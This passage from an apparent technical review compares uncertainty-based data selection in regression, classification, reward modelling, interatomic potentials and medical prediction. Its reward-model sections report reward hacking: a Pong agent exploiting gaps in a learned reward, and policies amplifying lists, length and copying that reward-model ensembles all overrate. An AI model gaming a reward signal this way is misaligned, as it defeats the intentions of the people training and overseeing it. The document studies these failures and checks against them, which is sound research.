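The hybrid was best on all three datasets, and it slightly outperformed a model trained on all the data. The paper calls that model its random baseline and notes that it had 43% more labels. The experiment lacks the most important comparison, which is with a random selection of the same size as the hybrid's. A random 560,000 examples might have done nearly as well as the full 800,000, so the experiment can't show how much any of the scores improved on random selection.

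The paper also doesn't test total variance (γ = 1). It argues that selecting data this way would get stuck in noisy regions, but the largest γ it tests is 0.5. On KuaiRec and Uber, this value did about as well as smaller ones or only slightly worse. On WeChat, it did no better than epistemic variance alone.

According to the paper, purely epistemic selection avoids noisy inputs and so leaves the variance output with too few of the examples it needs to learn the noise level. This is plausible, because labels in a noisy region help to estimate the noise there. If the predicted variance is half the true noise variance and the mean is correct, the expected Gaussian likelihood loss is higher than with the correct variance by ½(2 − 1 − log 2), or about 0.15, although the RMSE is the same.

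The results only partly support this explanation. If it is right, the hybrid should be better calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely. On WeChat, the calibration error was 0.0091 for the hybrid and 0.0135 for the epistemic variance. But with γ = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the hybrid's error was 0.0144, worse than with no noise term. On KuaiRec, the hybrid and the epistemic variance had nearly the same error (0.0120 and 0.0119), even though the hybrid had the better likelihood. On Uber, the errors were also close, at 0.0138 and 0.0142.

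The comparison also favored the hybrid because the γ reported for each dataset is the one with the best test likelihood of the four values tried. Picking the best of four noisy results makes a method look better than it is. The hybrid's lead over the epistemic variance was 0.008 on WeChat, a little more than two standard deviations of the hybrid's own runs, and 0.024 on KuaiRec, between one and two standard deviations. On Uber, the lead was well within the variation between runs.

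The poor result for the epistemic share on KuaiRec is harder to dismiss. If s² is the epistemic variance, σ² the noise variance and r = s²/(s² + σ²) the epistemic share, then for normal distributions the information gain from one label is

½ log(1 + s²/σ²) = −½ log(1 − r).

The gain rises with r, so ranking inputs by their epistemic share gives the same order as ranking them by information gain. In the earlier example, input A had an epistemic variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, while B had 0.5 and 0.1. The epistemic share is 0.10 at A and 0.83 at B, so this score selects B, the input with the higher information gain. The epistemic variance alone selects A, as does the hybrid with γ = 0.1, which scores A at 1.9 and B at 0.51.

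On KuaiRec, the score with the best theoretical justification performed by far the worst. Its RMSE was also worse, at 0.4620 compared with 0.4543 for the epistemic variance, so the problem was not limited to the noise estimate. This is possibly because dividing by the total variance makes the ranking very sensitive to the noise estimate. If the model underestimates the noise at some inputs, their epistemic share is too high and the rule keeps choosing them. The KuaiRec targets are also far from normally distributed, which makes the information gain formula only approximate and may also have contributed. The paper does not test either explanation.

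All the models in this experiment also fitted KuaiRec rather badly. The model trained on all the data had a negative log-likelihood of 1.75, compared with 1.37 for the same kind of model on KuaiRec in the paper's main experiment. The two experiments probably used different training settings or amounts of data. A difference of 0.02 between selection rules may not appear in a better model.

### Classification benchmarks

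The evidence from classification is less favourable to epistemic scores. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package for uncertainty estimation and use it to compare many methods in active learning. They ran each method with its own score, with random selection, and with two standard scores based on total uncertainty. One of these is *margin sampling*, which selects the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. This design helps distinguish gains due to the selection rule from gains due to the predictor.

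Hofman and colleagues trained a small network on two tabular datasets, starting with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen examples and adding 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. They measured accuracy averaged over the whole process. No method did better than the basic network with margin sampling, and most did not beat the basic network with random selection. The strongest uncertainty methods were calibration methods, which correct a classifier's probabilities and provide no epistemic estimate. For methods that provided both scores, selecting by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting by epistemic uncertainty.

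Another experiment used a larger network on the CIFAR-10 images, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Ensembles that selected data by uncertainty clearly beat the basic network with margin sampling, but mainly because ensembles predict better. Even with random selection, they matched the basic network with margin sampling. Selecting by total uncertainty again worked at least as well as selecting by epistemic uncertainty, although the difference was smaller than the substantial one on one of the tabular datasets.

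Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where labels are useful. They did not test this, but a simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose the probability of class 1 at x is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − b)/τ)),

where b is the unknown position of the boundary and τ is known. The *Fisher information* in a label measures how precisely such labels determine b. It is the squared derivative of p with respect to b, divided by the variance of the label, p(1 − p). The derivative is −p(1 − p)/τ, so the information is

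p(1 − p)/τ².

The information is therefore proportional to the variance of the label, so in this model the noisiest inputs are the most useful ones to label. The information is 0.25/τ² at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and about a fifth as much, 0.0475/τ², where p = 0.95.

In regression with normal noise of variance σ², the information a label provides about f(x) is 1/σ², so more noise always means less information. The advantage of selecting by total uncertainty in classification may therefore not carry over to regression. It may not hold for every classification task either. If a large region contains an even mixture of two classes, its labels are as noisy as those at a class boundary but don't help locate a boundary.

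### Selecting by the true reducible error

Selection by an epistemic estimate can fail because the estimate is poor or because epistemic uncertainty is the wrong criterion. Paplhám and colleagues separated these possibilities by using images that several people had labelled. They treated the distribution of these labels as the truth, calculated the model's true reducible error for every image in the pool, and selected the images where it was largest. This method is impractical because it requires the labels in advance, but it removes all the estimation problems described earlier, including model misfit that ensembles don't detect.

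The experiments used seven image classification datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species. In one version, each selected image came with the full distribution of its labels, and in the other it came with a single label. The reported result is the change in average accuracy over the labelling process, relative to random selection.

With full distributions, selecting by the true reducible error was better than random selection on three datasets (by 0.1% to 1.4%), equal on one and worse on three (by 0.2% to 2.8%). With single labels, it was worse on six of the seven datasets (by 1.0% to 7.4%) and better on the other (by 0.5%). Scores that the same network could calculate without knowing the truth, such as the entropy of its prediction, generally selected better labels.

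Part of the failure may come from a mismatch between two measures of error. The reducible error in these experiments is based on the log loss, which evaluates the predicted probabilities, while the final comparison counts how often the most probable class is correct. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.6 and 0.4, and the model predicts 0.99 and 0.01. The reducible log loss is

0.6 log(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18,

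which is large, but the model already chooses the right class. A label for this image could improve the probabilities without improving the accuracy there.

Paplhám and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of faces, where the target is the average viewer's impression of a person's age. The model predicts a distribution over whole numbers of years, so this is the closest of their tasks to regression. Selecting by the true reducible error worked better than random selection, by 2.8% with full distributions and 7.5% with single labels. The score and the final comparison both used the absolute error in years, so the two matched. Even on this task, standard scores such as entropy generally selected better labels than the true reducible error did.

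Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified the true reducible error, and by how well they selected data to label. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 on CIFAR-10 images and −0.08 on the age data, and the median across the other datasets with stable rankings was −0.06. With only fourteen methods, each correlation is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 0.3 if the true correlation is zero. But these results show no sign that methods with better epistemic estimates are also better at choosing what to label.

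### What could explain the differences

The experiments differ in several respects at once, as the table shows.

| Task | Type | Share of data labelled, or number of labels | Epistemic score against random | Epistemic score against total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tabular datasets (PFNs) | Regression | 1,024 to 2,048 | Better on three datasets, mixed overall | Slightly better in 7 of 10 comparisons |
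| Video watching and Uber rides | Regression | 20% to 70% | No comparison with equal numbers of labels | No comparison |
| Two tabular datasets | Classification | 1,000 to 11,000 | Most methods no better than a basic network with random labels | Worse |
| CIFAR-10 | Classification | 1,000 to 10,000 | Ensembles gain mainly from better prediction | No better |
| Images with several labels | Classification | Varies | True reducible error usually worse with single labels | True reducible error generally worse than entropy |
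| Apparent age | Age in years | Varies | True reducible error better by 2.8% to 7.5% | True reducible error generally worse than entropy |

Noise is the most obvious explanation, because the choice between epistemic and total variance can matter only when the noise varies between inputs. Bergna and colleagues conclude that epistemic selection helps most when noise is large relative to the uncertainty about the function. But their tasks also differ in many other ways, and the true noise levels in the five regression datasets are unknown. A more direct test would add noise of known variance to the targets in one region of a single dataset, then repeat the selection with stronger noise and everything else fixed.

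The two versions of the experiment by Paplhám and colleagues come closest to such a test, because a single label is noisier than the full distribution of labels for the same image. With the noisier labels, selecting by the true reducible error did worse relative to random selection on most of the classification datasets, but better on the age data. The level of noise alone therefore can't explain when this score works.

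Hofman and colleagues point out that a selection rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses, so their negative results may also reflect poor epistemic estimates. The experiments with the true reducible error test this directly, at least for classification. They suggest that even a perfect estimate would often not be enough, because it measures the model's current error on one image, not how much training on its label would improve predictions for other images. For regression, the only such test is the age task, where a perfect estimate did beat random selection.

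The size of the starting set may also matter, because a model trained on few labels has unreliable uncertainty estimates. None of these studies reports varying only this size. The PFNs have an advantage when the starting set is small because they train on simulated tasks before using any real labels, while most active learning methods have to learn both the function and their own uncertainty from the starting set.

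Differences between rules also shrink when the budget covers most of the pool. In the WeChat experiment, every rule started with the same 160,000 examples and selected 400,000 of the remaining 640,000. Any two selections of that size share at least 160,000 examples. Including the starting set, any two rules therefore shared at least 320,000 of their 560,000 training examples, so their similar results are unsurprising. For the PFNs, the rules selected only about a fifth of the pool, which left more room for their selections to differ.

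The studies also used different batch sizes, with Bergna and colleagues selecting one label at a time and Hofman and colleagues selecting 1,000 per round. In a large batch, the highest-scoring inputs may be near-duplicates, which wastes labels, while a random batch largely avoids this. Such duplication could explain some of the poor results on the tabular classification data, but neither study compares batch sizes on the same task, so the effect of batch size can't be separated from the effects of the task and the model.

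Finally, the experiments differ in how they measure error. On WeChat, the hybrid and the epistemic variance differed by only 0.3% in RMSE (0.8034 and 0.8062), but the hybrid's calibration error was about a third lower. The choice between them therefore matters mainly to users who rely on the predicted probabilities.

All of these experiments report averages over many test cases, which can stay almost the same even when a selection rule makes a few rare predictions much better or worse. The closest test of difficult cases is the separate result for WeChat users with short histories, where the epistemic variance was highest. The negative log-likelihood for these users was 2.0167 with epistemic selection, 2.0157 with the hybrid and 2.0176 with all the training data. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so epistemic selection didn't visibly harm predictions for these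 users, but it didn't clearly help them more than other users either.

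## Hidden errors in safety-relevant uses

Average accuracy is a poor guide where a rare mistake can do serious harm. In such uses, selecting data by uncertainty could keep a model's worst errors in place, through a loop with four steps:

1. The network misfits some region of the inputs.
2. Its variance output records the misfit as noise, and the members of an ensemble agree with one another there.
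3. The selection rule passes over the region, or a pruning rule drops its examples.
4. The network gets no new labels from the region, so the error stays.

In the following example, the true noise variance is 0.01 everywhere. In region R, which contains 5% of the inputs, every network's prediction is off by about 2. The variance output was trained on fresh residuals, so it predicts the noise plus the reducible error.

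| | Region R | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 5% | 95% |
| Reducible error | 4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted noise variance | 4.01 | 0.11 |
| Variance between ensemble members | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Calculated information gain from one label | 0.002 nats | 0.19 nats |

Ranking by ensemble variance or information gain puts R last, although labels there would correct by far the largest errors. Ranking by total variance puts R first (4.03 against 0.16), if only because it counts the misfit as noise and favors noisy inputs. The loop is therefore a risk mainly for rules designed to avoid noisy inputs.

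The simulation by Jiménez and colleagues showed the first two steps in the region where the true function oscillates. The third step follows from the second by the definition of the rule. The fourth is less certain, because labels from neighbouring regions might correct the error anyway. The ensemble's members might also disagree about R early on, when they have few examples, so that R receives labels before they settle on the same mistake.

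Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop. Jiménez and colleagues trained on random samples, and their ensemble's misfit shrank as those samples grew. The selection experiments by Bergna, Hofman, Paplhám and their colleagues reported averages, which can't show whether a rule left one region with too few labels. A fairly small experiment could test the loop directly. It would start with 50 random examples of the same oscillating function, add labels by ensemble variance in one run and at random in another, and record the number of labels and the true error in the oscillating region after each round. If the loop occurs, the ensemble-variance run should have fewer labels and a larger remaining error there than the random run.

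### What a filtered test set leaves out

Over all inputs in the example, the average reducible error is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.295. Suppose the developers remove the 5% of test cases with the highest predicted noise because they believe those targets are unpredictable. The average reducible error over the remaining cases is 0.1. Test targets also contain noise, so the developers would measure a mean squared error of 0.305 on the full test set and 0.11 on the filtered one. Filtering removes two thirds of the reducible error from the test result but does not improve the model.

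A random audit avoids this. If someone labels 59 deployment inputs drawn at random, the chance that none comes from R is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one input from a region is roughly three divided by the region's share of the inputs. The exact number is 299 for a share of 1% and 2,995 for a share of 0.1%.

An auditor whose sample includes an input from R must still recognise the problem. That would be easy here, because the residual in R is about 2, while residuals elsewhere have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the noise variance were 4 everywhere, a residual of 2 would be ordinary, and the auditor would need many labels from R to notice the problem. An audit of 59 inputs also gives only a rough estimate of the overall average, with a standard error of about 0.11 around the true value of 0.305.

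### Reward models

A *reward model* is a network that predicts a score for an AI system's output. Developers train it on human judgements, then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, the system learns to produce more of it, so an error that was rare in the reward model's predictions can become common in the system's outputs.

People find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one, so most reward models learn from comparisons. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability

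s(r₁ − r₂), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and r₁ and r₂ are the scores. The network predicts a number, as in regression, but its labels are categories, so results about reward models are partly results about classification.

A reward model's failure to fit the data can also be mistaken for noise. Suppose raters prefer the factually correct answer 95% of the time, but the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its best prediction is then one half for every pair, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the raters' actual choices have an entropy of only 0.20 nats. If every member of an ensemble predicts one half, the usual decomposition counts all 0.69 nats as aleatoric uncertainty, the same result as if the raters chose at random.

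Choosing comparisons by disagreement goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games by asking people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward predictors on bootstrap samples of the comparisons. They drew about ten candidate pairs for each pair they showed to a person, and chose those on which the three predictions varied most.

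They also repeated the experiments with random pairs, using 700 artificial comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They call their rule a crude approximation and say it worsened performance in some tasks. The artificial comparisons followed the true reward exactly, so this test gives little evidence of how well the rule works with noisy raters.

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The predictor learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns, because its changing behaviour leads to situations that the early comparisons did not cover.

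Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the same idea with language models, using human comparisons of text summaries. They fine-tuned every ensemble member from one pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and a different weighting of the examples. Each selection rule chose 4,096 comparisons to label. Choosing by ensemble variance or total uncertainty did not significantly beat random choice. Neither did *Thompson sampling*, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the example to which that member gives the highest reward.

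To find out why, they trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and compared the variance between members with the actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. The ensemble's overall probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. Earlier sections described the same pattern in regression, where the total uncertainty can be about right while its division into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong. The oracle was also a network, so the test misses any errors the oracle made about human preferences and passed on to the ensemble.

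Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They see a conflict between the two ways of reducing the number of labels needed. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the networks stay close to the pretrained model, but this closeness also keeps them from disagreeing where they are wrong.

### Errors that every member shares

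When a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, averaging several reward models helps less if they share errors. Suppose 16 outputs are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal with variance 1. The winning score is 1.77 too high on average. If five reward models make independent errors of this size, averaging their scores cuts the excess to 0.79. But if half of the variance comes from an error that all five models share, the excess is still 1.37, and the disagreement between the models reflects only the independent half.

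Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much diversity among reward models helps in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to select the best of 16 outputs, they selected different ones more than half the time.

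Ensembles of five reward models worked better when the models had different pretraining than when they shared the same pretraining. On a summarisation task, the outputs chosen using ensembles with different pretraining beat the original system's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Gleave and Irving's explanation therefore seems at least partly right.

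But more varied pretraining did not remove the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that training against the ensemble produced and that its members all rewarded:

- An assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The amount of text that summaries copied from the source also doubled.
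- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- The same summaries left out most of the specific numbers or mentioned them less often.

Raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training amplified these preferences far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but that training moves the system away from this boundary, towards outputs where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, a common precaution, does little when the members give similar scores.

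They did not use disagreement to choose new comparisons, but a rule that selects only outputs on which the ensemble disagrees would not select the lists. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses such a rule. Its disagreement score is 0 when all the reward models prefer the same clip and 1 when they split evenly, and the rule rejects any pair whose score does not exceed a positive threshold. If all the models prefer the wrong clip in a pair, the rule rejects that pair and people are not asked about it.

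### Preference selection since 2024

Selecting data by disagreement has worked fairly well in robot control. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout because it reliably gave the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection methods. Gleave and Irving also count it as an improvement on about three quarters of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. For language models, the newer results are mixed, and the most successful rules do not select for uncertainty alone.

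*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active rule first chose the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, this rule gave no consistent improvement over random selection in how often the trained model beat the original, and each round took about 20 times as long. It was the only active rule tested and does not use ensemble disagreement, so other rules might do better or worse.

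The averages did not show one possible benefit of active selection. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes destroyed the model's general abilities. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by −9.6 points on average with one automatic judge and −12.4 with another, with standard deviations of about 16 and 14 between runs. Under active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The gaps were far smaller for the other models. Oh and colleagues think active selection may prevent occasional collapses in fragile models. However, this is one group of experiments with large variation, and they report in their abstract that active selection did not prevent collapse significantly better than random selection, so the evidence for this benefit is tentative at most.

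*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Thirty language models answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model predicts each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picks two answers, and a large language model judges which is better. With as little as a sixth of the labels, the best rules matched or outperformed fixed ways of choosing pairs.

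Those rules favour pairs with a large difference in quality. One of them, *DeltaUCB*, picks the pair with the largest gap between the upper bound on the first answer's reward and the lower bound on the second's. The older rule *InfoMax* picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Suppose answers A and B have predicted rewards of 2 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while C and D have predicted rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the bounds are one standard deviation either side of the prediction, DeltaUCB picks A and B, while InfoMax picks C and D.

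DeltaUCB might therefore expose some shared errors that disagreement would miss. If A scores highly only because it is a list, a judge who prefers B will contradict the whole ensemble. Melikidze and colleagues did not design or test the rule for this purpose. Their setup also has weaknesses for this use, because the networks share one frozen language model and the judge, also a language model, may favor the same lists.

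Work on the uncertainty estimates themselves is at a similar stage. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for reward models that give upper and lower bounds as well as a score. It requires the bounds to be calibrated against the true preference probabilities, which is hard to achieve because each comparison shows a single choice rather than a probability. It attributes epistemic uncertainty to training on a finite dataset, but this explanation is incomplete if the reward model would still miss a feature when trained on more data of the same kind.

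*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several methods on three preference datasets, including dropout and ensembles, and found that they performed inconsistently across datasets and measures. Its own method did best, and reduced one measure of error from 0.052 to 0.016. The evaluation ranks examples by uncertainty and measures the error on the more certain ones, so it penalises confident mistakes. However, like the filtered test set, it leaves out performance on the examples with high uncertainty, which is where a misfit counted as noise would end up. The result therefore supports using the scores to decide which predictions to trust, but not which examples to drop from a reward model's training data.

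### Where a learned feature stays valid

A related argument comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Suppose developers find a pattern of activity inside a network that seems to represent a concept such as honesty, and train a system to maximise it. The pattern may match the concept well on ordinary inputs, but strong optimisation searches for unusual inputs that make the pattern as active as possible, and the match may not hold there. An estimate of where the match holds would show when to stop relying on the pattern or ask a person.

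Neither kind of uncertainty provides that estimate. Networks learn aleatoric uncertainty from labelled outcomes, and human values have no ground-truth labels. Ensemble disagreement measures how consistently one training procedure leads to the same answer. It leaves out doubt about whether that procedure, or the method of finding the feature, was right. Finding the "same" feature in a dozen networks and measuring how much it varies would still only cover variation under a single method of finding it.

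An optimiser strong enough to find inputs with misleadingly high scores can probably also find some with misleadingly low uncertainty. The reward model results give the argument some support, since models with different pretraining agreed about the lists, but the argument does not provide a way to calculate the missing quantity. Even the correct answer is unclear, because the developers are trying to communicate an intention through data and network design, and the uncertainty is about how to interpret that intention.

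### Interatomic potentials

Materials scientists and chemists use *interatomic potentials* to simulate how atoms move. A neural network potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces are the negative derivatives of that energy with respect to the atoms' positions. The training targets usually come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations.

Unlike a rater's choices, these targets are almost free of noise. Repeating the same calculation gives the same energy, apart from small numerical errors. But many potentials use only the positions of atoms within a certain distance of each other. The positions of more distant atoms are then missing from the network's inputs, so their effects count as noise given those inputs. If such a network predicts a high noise variance in some region, either its inputs omit something that matters or it has misfitted the function. Developers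 can address either problem, so it would be a mistake for a selection rule to avoid the region as noisy.

Small errors in energy can also mean large errors in force, which a test of energies alone could miss. If the error in the predicted energy is a sine wave with amplitude 0.01 electronvolts and wavelength 0.5 ångströms, the force error reaches 0.01 × 2π/0.5, or about 0.13 electronvolts per ångström.

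Rare errors matter more in simulations. Suppose one step in 100,000 enters a region where the potential is badly wrong. A random test of 1,000 configurations has about a 1% chance of including one from that region, but a simulation of a million steps would enter the region about ten times on average. A single visit could push the atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the potential's training data and make the rest of the run unusable.

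This is a good case for uncertainty-based selection. The developers can run the simulation with an ensemble, stop when the predicted forces disagree, and calculate the correct forces for that configuration. This finds failures that a small random sample would miss, but only those on which the ensemble members disagree. If all the members predict the same wrong energy barrier between two arrangements, the simulation can run smoothly and give the wrong reaction rate. A fair test would therefore compare uncertainty-based and random selection using the same number of quantum calculations, and measure force errors and simulation failures as well as the average energy error.

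### Patients with ambiguous outcomes

In medicine, removing uncertain examples can mean removing patients. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues, 2022) sorts patients by how a classifier's predictions change during training. P is the probability that the model gives to the patient's actual outcome at each saved checkpoint. The aleatoric estimate is the average of P(1 − P) over the checkpoints, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of P. Patients are "easy" if the model is confident and right, "hard" if confident and wrong, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

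A patient with P = 0.5 at every stage has the highest possible aleatoric estimate, 0.25, and an epistemic estimate of zero. Seedat and colleagues consider this sensible, because the features cannot separate patients whose outcomes differ. But a model that has failed to learn a real pattern would produce the same numbers.

One of their results suggests this happens. They trained models on four medical datasets and then retrained them with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group. The table gives the models' accuracies.

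| Dataset | Other patients | Ambiguous patients | Ambiguous patients after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.935 | 0.740 | 0.741 |
| Covid-19 | 0.832 | 0.629 | 0.633 |
| Seriously ill adults | 0.858 | 0.621 | 0.622 |
| Fetal monitoring | 0.970 | 0.575 | 0.701 |

Retraining hardly helped on the first three datasets, as expected if the outcomes are mostly noise given the features. On the fetal data, accuracy rose by almost 13 points with no new features. Two other retraining methods gave 0.695 and 0.698, so the gain is probably not due to chance. So much of the error for these patients was reducible, even though the method had sorted them by a measure of irreducible uncertainty.

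Seedat and colleagues also tried removing ambiguous patients from the training data. They trained on prostate cancer patients in the United States and tested on patients in the United Kingdom, and vice versa. In both directions, performance improved steadily as they removed more ambiguous patients. The main comparison gives only overall performance, so it doesn't show how performance changed for ambiguous patients in the test data. The accuracies in the table imply that about half of all patients are in the ambiguous group. If accuracy rose from 0.935 to 0.965 for the other patients but fell from 0.740 to 0.720 for the ambiguous group, overall accuracy would still improve.

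The usual response to uncertain cases is to refer them to a doctor. This assumes that the model is less accurate where it is more uncertain. Seedat and colleagues give an example where this held across all patients, but among ambiguous patients, accuracy rose as they included cases with higher uncertainty. A hospital that used the uncertainty score to decide which ambiguous patients a doctor should see would have referred the wrong ones.

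These are classification results from 2022, with models that are now old, so they don't establish how often a modern regression model would fail in this way. They are still a reason to report results for the patients a filter would remove.

### Checks that do not depend on the score

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking separately for misfit, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several uncertainty methods together. The first recommendation is stronger because, although different methods can detect different kinds of variance, an ensemble, dropout and a last-layer method could all give low epistemic estimates in region R. Their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

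Developers should take the held-out data from the inputs that the model will receive in use, without choosing or filtering them by the model's own score. A test set drawn from the selected training data has the same gaps as that data, and weighting cannot make up for a region from which the selection rule never chose any inputs. If the region of concern, R, contains 5% of inputs, a random sample of 59 is a reasonable minimum, but it would include only about three inputs from R. Developers would need a sample of 600 to get about 30.

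They can save labels by also taking a random sample from the 5% of inputs with the highest predicted noise. In the example, this group is exactly R, so 20 labels would be enough to show a mean squared error of about 4 there. The overall average is then the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the inputs. This extra sample should not replace the fully random one, because only the fully random one protects against large errors where both the predicted noise and the disagreement are low.

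High error in the extra sample could still come from noise, and labeling the same inputs more than once can show whether it does. If the noise in R were normal with variance 4.01, two measurements at one input would fall within 0.3 of each other only about 8% of the time, compared with about 97% for the true variance of 0.01. Three pairs that close would be strong evidence that the predicted variance included error from a poor fit.

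The equivalent for a reward model is to ask two raters to compare the same pair of outputs. In the example with factual answers, two independent raters would agree about 90% of the time, or on about 18 of 20 pairs, compared with 50%, or about 10 pairs, if they chose at random. Disagreement between raters would then not explain why the reward model predicts one half.

However, raters can agree and still be wrong. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers on that project blamed time pressure, which led raters to prefer copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. More raters under the same pressure would have had the same preference. Fixing an error like this requires better measurement, such as giving raters more time per comparison or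 having an expert check a few of the labels.

The same applies when a model does the judging. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their systems with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and again with a general language model that was not trained on them. The language model detected more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. Oh and colleagues found a starker gap when they trained against a weak judge. In some runs, the judge preferred the new model's answers over 90% of the time, while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

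Measuring the error in each subgroup is the easiest check, because it needs no new labels if the test set is large enough. The obvious subgroups are those people already care about, such as patients from each hospital or types of chemical bond, but these can miss a misfit that depends on a combination of features. Sorting the test cases by predicted noise and reporting the error in each tenth can reveal some of these misfits, and makes it hard for a filter to remove the worst cases unnoticed. The average error in a group of only three cases can be far too high or too low, and anyone who searches hundreds of groups will find some that look bad by chance. A fresh random sample from the suspicious group would show whether the problem is real.
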